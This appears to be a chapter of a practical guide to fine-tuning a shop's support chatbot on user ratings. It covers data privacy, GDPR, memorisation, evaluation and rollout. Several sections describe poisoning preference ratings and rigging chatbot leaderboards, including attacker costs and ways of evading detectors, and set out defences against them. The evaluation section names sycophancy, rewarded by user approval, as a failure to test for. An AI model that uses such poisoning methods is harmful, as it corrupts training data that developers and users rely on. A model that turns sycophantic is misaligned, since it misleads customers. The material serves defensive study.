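The clearest real cases of rating abuse come from systems older than today's assistants. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to corrupt the training data for Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. In 2017, a group from the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's public ranking in two app stores. Neither case involved a language model, but both show that people will abuse a feedback button when they have something to gain.

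Votes comparing chatbots can also be abused. Chatbot Arena hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple classifier could identify a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, moving a leading model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes, and lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempt when the paper appeared. These results concern rankings and don't show how dishonest votes would affect a model trained on them, but teams do train on Arena votes.

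### Which defences work?

Blocking attackers completely is unrealistic, since anyone with enough money can hire real people to rate. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* therefore measures defences by how much they add to the attacker's cost:

cost = ⌈N / m⌉ × price of an account + N × price of an action + preparation

Here N is the number of ratings the attacker needs, m is the number each account may give, and the brackets mean rounding up. Without defences, attacking Chatbot Arena would have cost about $440, nearly all of it for preparation. Logins make accounts more expensive, rate limits lower m, and tests that block automated software raise the cost of each action.

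With the cap of three ratings per user suggested earlier, an attacker would need seven accounts to submit 20 false thumbs up, and 67 to submit Hillel and colleagues' 200 poisoned ratings. Creating that many accounts would hardly slow an attacker down if they are free. The support team could count only ratings from customers with a completed order, so that an attacker would have to buy something with each account. This would exclude people who ask questions before buying, so the team should apply the restriction only to the training file and keep the other ratings for its dashboard.

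Looking for suspicious voting patterns is less reliable. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), attackers who voted normally about a fifth of the time reduced the detector's accuracy to 20% and lost less than 15% of their gain in rank. Filtering out unlikely votes still left their model more than six places higher. A company has one advantage over Chatbot Arena because its ratings are private, so an attacker can't look up what normal ones look like.

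Another approach is to look for people whose ratings disagree with everyone else's. Ju, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), using a small classifier that learned from users to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. They split the data into parts, trained on all but one, and compared the model's predictions with the users' labels on the part left out. They then removed labels that disagreed with the model, users who disagreed too often, or both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate.

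| Users | No filter | Remove labels | Remove users | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Half reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% |
| Half mark everything as safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Half send only subtly unsafe messages, marked as safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

Combining both filters worked best against most kinds of troll, but it could also flag good data. When half of the users reversed most of their labels, only 54% of the labels the combined filter flagged were wrong.

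In the last row, every filter in the table made the classifier worse. The user-removal filter flagged only trolls' messages, but it missed over a third of them and still gave the highest error rate. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because nobody labelled such difficult messages correctly, so the data contained nothing to contradict the trolls. Coordinated thumbs up on a rare question also go uncontradicted. The method also needs several ratings per person (the simulated users had about ten each), but most of the shop's customers leave one. A customer with unusual but honest tastes can also look just like a troll.

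*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence for preference pairs that doesn't need to identify attackers. It calculates how much damage reversing each pair could do, then removes the most dangerous pairs before training, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. In a test with 160,000 pairs, 30% of them reversed, the defence cut the KL divergence relative to a cleanly trained model from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker had chosen the most damaging pairs. Against an attacker with a specific target, it improved on a simple penalty for drift by only 9%.

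This defence removes the pairs whose answers differ most. Honest pairs of this kind teach the model a lot, so when attackers reverse only a few labels, removing them can do more harm than the attack. The main tests used simple models built on fixed text features instead of full language models. A team with a few hundred pairs and no sign of tampering has little reason to use this defence.

The support team can probably protect itself best by checking the liked answers. If 20 accounts like an answer that promises free return postage, someone who compares it with the returns policy will reject it without knowing who owns the accounts. One person can read 400 liked answers in a day or two. She should also look for chats in which the user dictated the answer and then liked it, since real customers have little reason to do this. For classifiers, Bursztein also recommends comparing each new version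 with the old one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it passes a fixed set of cases with known answers. For a chatbot, those cases should include rare questions, where a few ratings have the most influence.

### What happens to a rated chat?

A rating can also put private data into the export, because the customer's message is saved with it. Suppose a customer writes that she missed the return deadline because her mother was in hospital, and asks the courier to collect the coat from her neighbour, whose name and phone number she gives. If she gives the answer a thumbs up, the exported record contains her mother's hospital stay and her neighbour's name and number, even though neither her mother nor her neighbour submitted the rating.

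Users may also not realise that a rating can override their privacy settings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still rate answers in ChatGPT, and the company may then use the whole conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the entire rated conversation from personal accounts for up to five years and may train on it. It states no exception for people who have turned training off.

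| Service | Does it train on ordinary chats? | What can a rating change? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation |
| Claude, business | Not by default | Anthropic may train on the whole conversation |
| ChatGPT, personal | Unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Not by default | A thumbs down in the test page can share the conversation and uploaded files |

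Business customers have more control. According to the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for everyone. OpenAI's test page offers the thumbs-down button only if the organisation has enabled feedback sharing. A company that has promised its clients confidentiality should check these settings, because one employee's thumbs up could send a client's documents to the provider as training data.

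Both companies try to reduce the personal details they keep. OpenAI takes steps to remove some personal information before training. Anthropic separates the rated chat from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with the same user's other chats. It leaves out raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, but keeps anything the user copied into the conversation. Separating the ID would do little to protect the neighbour, whose name and number are in the text.

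The support team's own rating buttons send nothing to a model provider unless the team sets them up to. Open WebUI, for example, shares ratings only if someone opts in. Otherwise, the exported file leaves the company only when someone uploads it, for instance to a hosted fine-tuning service, so the team should remove names, numbers and addresses first.

### How a small training file ends up in the weights

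A model can learn private details word for word because the SFT loss most heavily penalises text to which the model assigns a low probability. A model that has never seen a particular random order number assigns each digit a probability of about 0.1, which adds 2.30 to the loss. An eight-digit number adds 18.4, more than a long, predictable sentence about return periods. No general rule predicts those digits, so the model can lower this part of the loss only by memorising them.

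The model is less likely to memorise a customer's number if the number also appears in the prompt. It can then copy the number, so the digits are already probable and training on them changes little. But if the export has dropped the order record that the assistant looked up, the answer contains a number that is not in the prompt, and training encourages the model to memorise it. The same missing context also teaches the model to invent return periods.

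Several training choices affect how much private data the model retains. Training only on the rated answer avoids teaching the model to reproduce the customer's messages, which contain most of the private details. Each extra pass through a small file makes the model more likely to memorise it. In DPO, details in an opening shared by both answers cancel out of the loss, but an address that appears only in the chosen answer does not.

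The team can measure memorisation by adding an invented order number to a few training records. After training, it compares the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to 1,000 other random numbers in the same sentence. If the invented number is the most probable, the model has probably memorised real ones too.

Attackers can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data without extracting any text. Bursztein describes attacks that use copies of the model to do this. This may reveal little about a shop's customers, but the fact that someone used an addiction helpline's chat is itself sensitive. One defence is to train several models on separate parts of the data and add noise when combining their answers, so that no single record has much influence. With only 1,400 ratings, enough noise to hide one customer could easily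 obscure most of what the models learned from the others.

### Why deleting a record isn't enough

Deleting a chat from the log doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Anthropic, for example, keeps a deleted chat out of future training, but the data remains in existing models and in training runs already under way. Training adds up many small changes to the same weights, and each change depends on the ones before it. No separate part of the weights holds one customer's data, so the team can't simply subtract her record.

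The reliable way to remove a record's influence from a model is to retrain without that record. This is very expensive for a large general model, but one KTO pass over the support team's ratings takes only 44 steps. The amount of work depends on how the team organises its monthly rounds. If a customer whose chat was in the January file asks for deletion in June, and each version was built on the previous one, the team has to repeat every round from January onward. If the team instead trains each version from the original model on all the records it still holds, one new run is enough.

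The team has to be able to find a particular customer's records. If it has permanently separated the ratings from the people who gave them, it can't look up that customer's chats or limit how many ratings each person contributes. The team can do both if it gives each customer a random code and stores the key linking codes to customers separately.

### Consent, purpose and erasure under European law

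The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still applies after the company replaces names with codes, because the company can still connect the codes to people. It therefore needs a legal basis for training on the chats. Consent has to be informed and specific, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down counts as consent to training only if the interface has made that use clear. The customer also can't consent for her neighbour. The mother's hospital stay is health data, which has stricter rules, and the team should remove it.

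A company can instead rely on its legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, accepted in a December 2024 opinion that this can be a legal basis for developing AI models. The company must have a lawful interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. Someone who asks a shop about a coat expects it to use her message to answer her. Training a model on the message is a further purpose, so the shop must tell her about it and either show that it is compatible with answering her or have a separate legal basis for it.

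The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in many situations, for example when they withdraw consent and the company has no other basis for keeping it. Whether this right applies to a trained model depends on whether the model still contains personal data. The Board considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order the company to delete the training data or even the model.

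France's data protection authority, the CNIL, said in February 2025 that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns a trained model. A team that can retrain its model in 44 steps would struggle to justify a refusal on those grounds.

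## How can a team tell whether the tuned model is better?

The ratings that the support team held back are all for answers the old model wrote, so the team can use them to test only whether training has made liked answers more probable relative to disliked ones. A model can pass that test by learning the biases in the ratings.

A tuned model can score well on held-out ratings without having learned anything about what makes an answer good. Of the team's thumbs up, 300 are for answers about deliveries and 100 for answers about refunds. Of its thumbs down, 100 are for delivery answers and 900 for refund answers. Suppose tuning has taught the model only to rank any delivery answer above any refund answer, and the team tests it on pairs of one liked and one disliked answer, drawn at random from held-out ratings with the same mix. In 67.5% of pairs, the liked answer is about a delivery and the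 disliked one about a refund, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 30%, both answers are on the same topic, so the model has to guess and gets about half of them right. Its overall score is 82.5%.

Comparing answers only within a topic removes this shortcut but leaves others, such as the extra ratings that "Did that help?" attracts. Holding back more ratings for testing doesn't help either, because they come from the same self-selected customers, who may be happier or unhappier than those who don't rate. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) covers 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods firm, of which 6% ended with a rating. A language model that read all the transcripts estimated that customers who left no rating were less satisfied than those who did (2.91 against 3.62).

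### Tests before any customer sees the model

The plan starts with a fixed set of questions that have known answers. Someone who knows the shop's rules could write 200 of them, including rare ones about gift cards, and put the relevant policy page in each prompt as the live software would. Both models answer every question several times, because a sampled answer can be right once and wrong the next time.

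The set should also include tasks unrelated to returns and deliveries. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) tested fine-tuning for customer support on thirteen models. It describes specialised models whose performance collapsed on other tasks and models that lost earlier skills after successive updates.

The team should next test the model for the behaviors that user approval tends to reward. The test questions should resemble the shop's own chats, because general benchmarks missed much of the damage in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

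| Check | What to ask both models | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The same question with and without a wrong return period stated by the customer; an objection to a correct answer | The tuned model gives in more often |
| Refusals | Requests the shop must refuse, each beside a similar one it must grant | More false promises, or more refusals of valid requests |
| Length | The same 200 questions, counting words | Longer answers that are no more often correct |
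| Safety | Harmful requests, including some for another customer's address | More harmful answers |

The team should set a limit for each check before it sees the results. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process when it launched the GPT-4o update, and the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company has since promised to hold back a model over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test results are good.

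A model that passes goes on to a blind comparison by someone who knows the job. The team draws 300 chats at random from all traffic, rated or not, and has both models reply to the same customer message in each. The reviewer has the policy and the order record, but doesn't know which model wrote which reply. She marks serious errors, then picks the better reply or calls a tie. If she calls 150 ties, the tuned model has to win at least 88 of the other 150 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If she finds no serious errors in the tuned model's 300 replies, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%.

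*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a support agent that answers questions about a referral programme. The team would deploy the agent only if fewer than 5% of reviewed conversation segments contained a critical error. Experts found one in 0.7% of 722 segments (95% interval 0.3% to 1.6%). The team trained the agent with reinforcement learning on replies by human staff rather than on user ratings, so the results are useful here only as evidence about testing.

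An AI judge would be cheaper than a reviewer, but AI judges miss real fixes and can be poor at predicting what users like. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), a study of personalised research reports, four AI judges predicted users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common verdict.

### Did the ratings make the difference?

Suppose the tuned model answers 84% of the fixed questions correctly and the old one 80%. The ratings may have contributed little to this gain, because training on any of the shop's chats could have taught the model the usual format and vocabulary. A control run on shuffled labels separates the two effects. The team randomly reassigns the same 400 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down among the 1,400 answers, then repeats the training with all other settings unchanged. If the shuffled run reaches 83%, the ratings account for only one of the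 four points.

Shuffling the existing labels among the answers is better than tossing a coin for each answer, which would produce about 700 likes and change the balance that KTO depends on. Shuffling within each topic is better still, because refund answers then keep their 10% of likes and any remaining difference comes from how users rated particular answers. For DPO, a coin toss decides which answer in each pair counts as chosen. For filtered SFT, the control trains on 400 randomly drawn rated answers, with the same number from each topic as in the real file.

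The shuffle has to be complete, because a model can still learn from partly corrupted labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports that a small, old model trained with DPO picked the preferred answer 63.3% of the time with the original labels and 57.0% of the time after researchers reversed 40% of them at random.

Random labels can produce large gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in which random rewards raised accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

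Researchers disagree about the cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. Given 60% of each problem's text, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that some random updates reinforce useful behaviour the model could already produce. Both explanations are reasons to write new test questions and run the control, though neither predicts how large the effect would be with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

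Gwak and Ritter (2026) ran a similar control for DPO in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They paired correct answers to mathematics problems and chose the preferred answer in each pair using a score based on the model's own token probabilities. Training on these pairs gave an average test score 1.25 points higher than training on random pairs for the same problems. A team that only compared the model before and after training could not have separated this small gain from the other effects of training.

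With 1,400 ratings, two runs on the same file can differ by chance, so the team should repeat both the real and the shuffled run at least three times. Each KTO pass is only 44 steps, so the repeats take little compute. The team should judge all the runs by the fixed questions or the blind reviewer, because on held-out ratings the real run could score higher just by learning the biases that shuffling removes.

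### Cheaper uses of the same ratings

The team can use the 1,000 thumbs down to find faults it can fix without training. If the assistant still says customers have 30 days to return items because its document index contains the outdated returns page from September, replacing that page corrects future answers. Fine-tuning would instead train the model to contradict the document in its prompt.

Stoianov and colleagues searched for such gaps systematically by checking 8,680 factual claims in replies by human staff. The agent's documents and customer records didn't fully support a quarter of the claims. About half of the gaps concerned missing or incomplete customer records, which rewriting the documents wouldn't have fixed. Once the documents were in order, better search made almost no difference. Giving the final agent the right passages lowered its hallucination rate only from 8.3% to 8.2%.

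Better prompts and tools can also achieve a great deal. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) improved an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at the digital bank Nubank, without fine-tuning it. They wrote automated tests based on experts' labels, used them to find faults, and corrected the prompt or tools responsible. The share of customers who solved their problem without human help was 29 percentage points higher than with the earliest version. That version could only search documents and transfer customers to staff, so part of the gain came from letting the agent reissue cards.

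Fine-tuning reduced hallucinations much more than prompting did in the open model that Stoianov and colleagues used. An automated search for a better prompt cut the share of its text answers with hallucinations from 68.6% to 58.6%, while supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model, cut it to 13.6%. But GPT-5.5 itself reached 17.5% without fine-tuning. In a live trial, it closed 85.2% of conversations without a human, against 84.4% for the best tuned model. The company preferred its own model to control costs and avoid relying on an outside service. A team without those constraints should test a newer model before tuning an older one.

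Feedback can also be more useful as corrected examples than as preferences. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to operate a company's support software while staff accepted or corrected its suggestions. Adding 40,000 corrections to the supervised training data raised accuracy on previously rejected cases from 14.9% to 25.7%. Preference training on the same feedback brought no gain. Noise is one likely reason, since 37% of rejections reflected a staff member's own preference or an optional step.

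Each thumbs down can also become a permanent test case. Some complaints are about speed or tone, so Langfuse's *Turn user feedback on AI responses into evaluation datasets* recommends reading a sample first, then storing the question with the answer an expert would have given. The team tests every later change to the prompt or model on a fixed version of this set and blocks changes that score too low.

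The old model has to answer these questions again, just as the tuned model does. Its logged answers were selected because they failed, so they score close to zero. If the old model gives the right return period 60% of the time, it will score about 60% on a fresh attempt, and a tuned model that also scores 60% is no better. The fairest comparison is between the tuned model and the old one with repaired documents and the best prompt the team can write.

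### Outcomes to measure in a live test

A model that does better in offline tests can still do worse with customers. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their agent to follow the templates that staff used. It won 74.2% of the offline comparisons that didn't end in a tie, but closed only 78.6% of live conversations without a human, against 84.4% for the rival version. At Nubank, by contrast, offline scores closely tracked live results across the agent's versions. This may be because Nubank tested for specific failures, such as not checking the delivery data, while Stoianov and colleagues measured resemblance to staff.

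*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer failure. A company used DPO on simulated conversations to reduce faults in its mental health chatbot. In the live test, the share of messages with a fault rose from 2.71% to 3.56% in one of three models and didn't change significantly in the other two.

An A/B test should assign each customer to one model for all their chats. Both versions have to run at the same time, because ratings change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that the share of thumbs up among rated Claude conversations fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 73.4% in November. Whatever caused the drop, a team that compared one month with the next could easily attribute a change of that size to a new model.

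A team should judge the tuned model mainly by an outcome that doesn't depend on which users leave ratings. Stoianov and colleagues measured how many conversations closed without a human. They also counted customers who came back within 48 hours, since a closed chat may leave the problem unsolved. Over eight days, with about 17,500 conversations per version, their agent closed 80.8% without a human, compared with 63.3% for the scripted bot it replaced. Repeat contacts fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, measures whether the assistant's edits stay in the user's code.

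Measures based on the assistant's wording are less reliable. In a live test described in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), replies offering to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but actual handovers barely changed (8.56% to 8.20%). The steady handover rate was reassuring about access to human help, but it meant that staff would have been saved almost no work.

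### Why thumbs would take five months

The support team might hope to raise its share of thumbs up from 28.6% to 31.6%. The number of ratings it needs for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is about 3,660 ratings. Customers rate 1.4% of chats, so each version needs about 261,000 chats, and the test takes just over five months of all the shop's traffic. One month would reliably reveal only a rise of about 7 points.

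A test based on repeat contacts takes far less time because the team can observe them for every customer. The table is based on the assumptions that 30% of customers now come back within 48 hours and that each customer has one chat.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Chats per version | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of thumbs up | 28.6% to 31.6% | 261,000 | 5 months |
| Repeat contacts | 30% to 27% | 3,500 | 2 days |
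| Repeat contacts | 30% to 29% | 33,000 | 3 weeks |

Even the two-day test should run for at least a full week, since weekend customers may have different problems.

**Repeat raters make the thumbs test longer.** Ten ratings from one person contain less information than ten from different people. The required number grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, and m is the number of ratings left by the author of a typical rating. In the earlier example, 20 customers leave 30 ratings each and 800 leave one, which makes m 13.4. If ρ is 0.3, the factor is 4.7 and the test takes about two years, even if different people rate every month. Keeping at most three ratings per person leaves only 860 a month, but it reduces the factor to 1.04 and the test to nine months.

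**A change in who rates can look like an improvement.** Suppose 80% of answers are good both before and after tuning, but the tuned model asks "Did that help?" more often, and customers rate 0.58% of good answers instead of 0.50%. The month's thumbs up rise from 400 to 464 while the thumbs down stay at 1,000, so the share of thumbs up rises from 28.6% to 31.7% even though no answer has improved. Gupta and colleagues warn that an AI agent's satisfaction score can also rise when difficult customers are handed to staff before they can rate.

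Any rate can mislead when its denominator changes. Cursor reported that a new code-suggestion model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, not 28% more. They did benefit from having fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss.

A team can detect some of these changes by counting thumbs per 1,000 chats. If rating habits stayed the same, a rise to 31.6% would mean that good answers had increased from 80% to 82.2%, and thumbs down would fall from 10 to 8.9 per 1,000 chats. In the "Did that help?" example, thumbs down stay at 10. But thumbs down can also fall because dissatisfied customers stop rating, so the team still needs to confirm an improvement with a random sample of chats.

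### When to stop and when to roll back

Checking an A/B test every few days and stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive more likely. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of one rises from 5% to about 19%. Before the test starts, the team should write down the main outcome, the smallest gain worth having and the end date, and it should claim an improvement only at the end. It can still stop the test at any time if the tuned model is causing harm.

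Nubank gave each new version 1% of traffic at first. For the shop, that is about 33 chats a day, few enough for one person to read them all. Only about 14 thumbs would be expected in a month at this stage, too few to serve as an alarm. The limits below are starting points that a team should adapt to how serious its own errors would be.

| Stage | Traffic on the tuned model | Roll back if |
|---|---|---|
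| First week | 1% | A reader finds a serious error, and the old model avoids it in repeated attempts at the same chat |
| Second week | 10% | Repeat contacts or handovers are significantly worse, or serious errors exceed the agreed limit |
| Main test | 50% | The same limits, checked weekly, or a new failure on sycophancy or safety |
| After launch | 95% | Repeat contacts stay above the old model's level for two weeks |

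A rollback can be limited to some types of request. Borovkov and colleagues monitored each type separately and turned off automation only where results had deteriorated. The shop could send refund questions back to the old model and leave deliveries with the new one. Whether the rollback is partial or full, the shop has to keep the old model, system prompt and document index ready as a set, and practise the switch before the launch. Ratings of the withdrawn version should stay labelled with its version number, because the answers users liked could bring the fault back in the next training run.

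If the main test shows no clear gain, the team should keep the old model, since the tuned one adds cost and risk. If the tuned model does better, leaving 5% of customers on the old one for several months lets the team see whether the gain lasts. Stoianov and colleagues monitored their agent for about five weeks after an eight-day test, and say that even this doesn't establish how it will perform when products, rules or customers' questions change.
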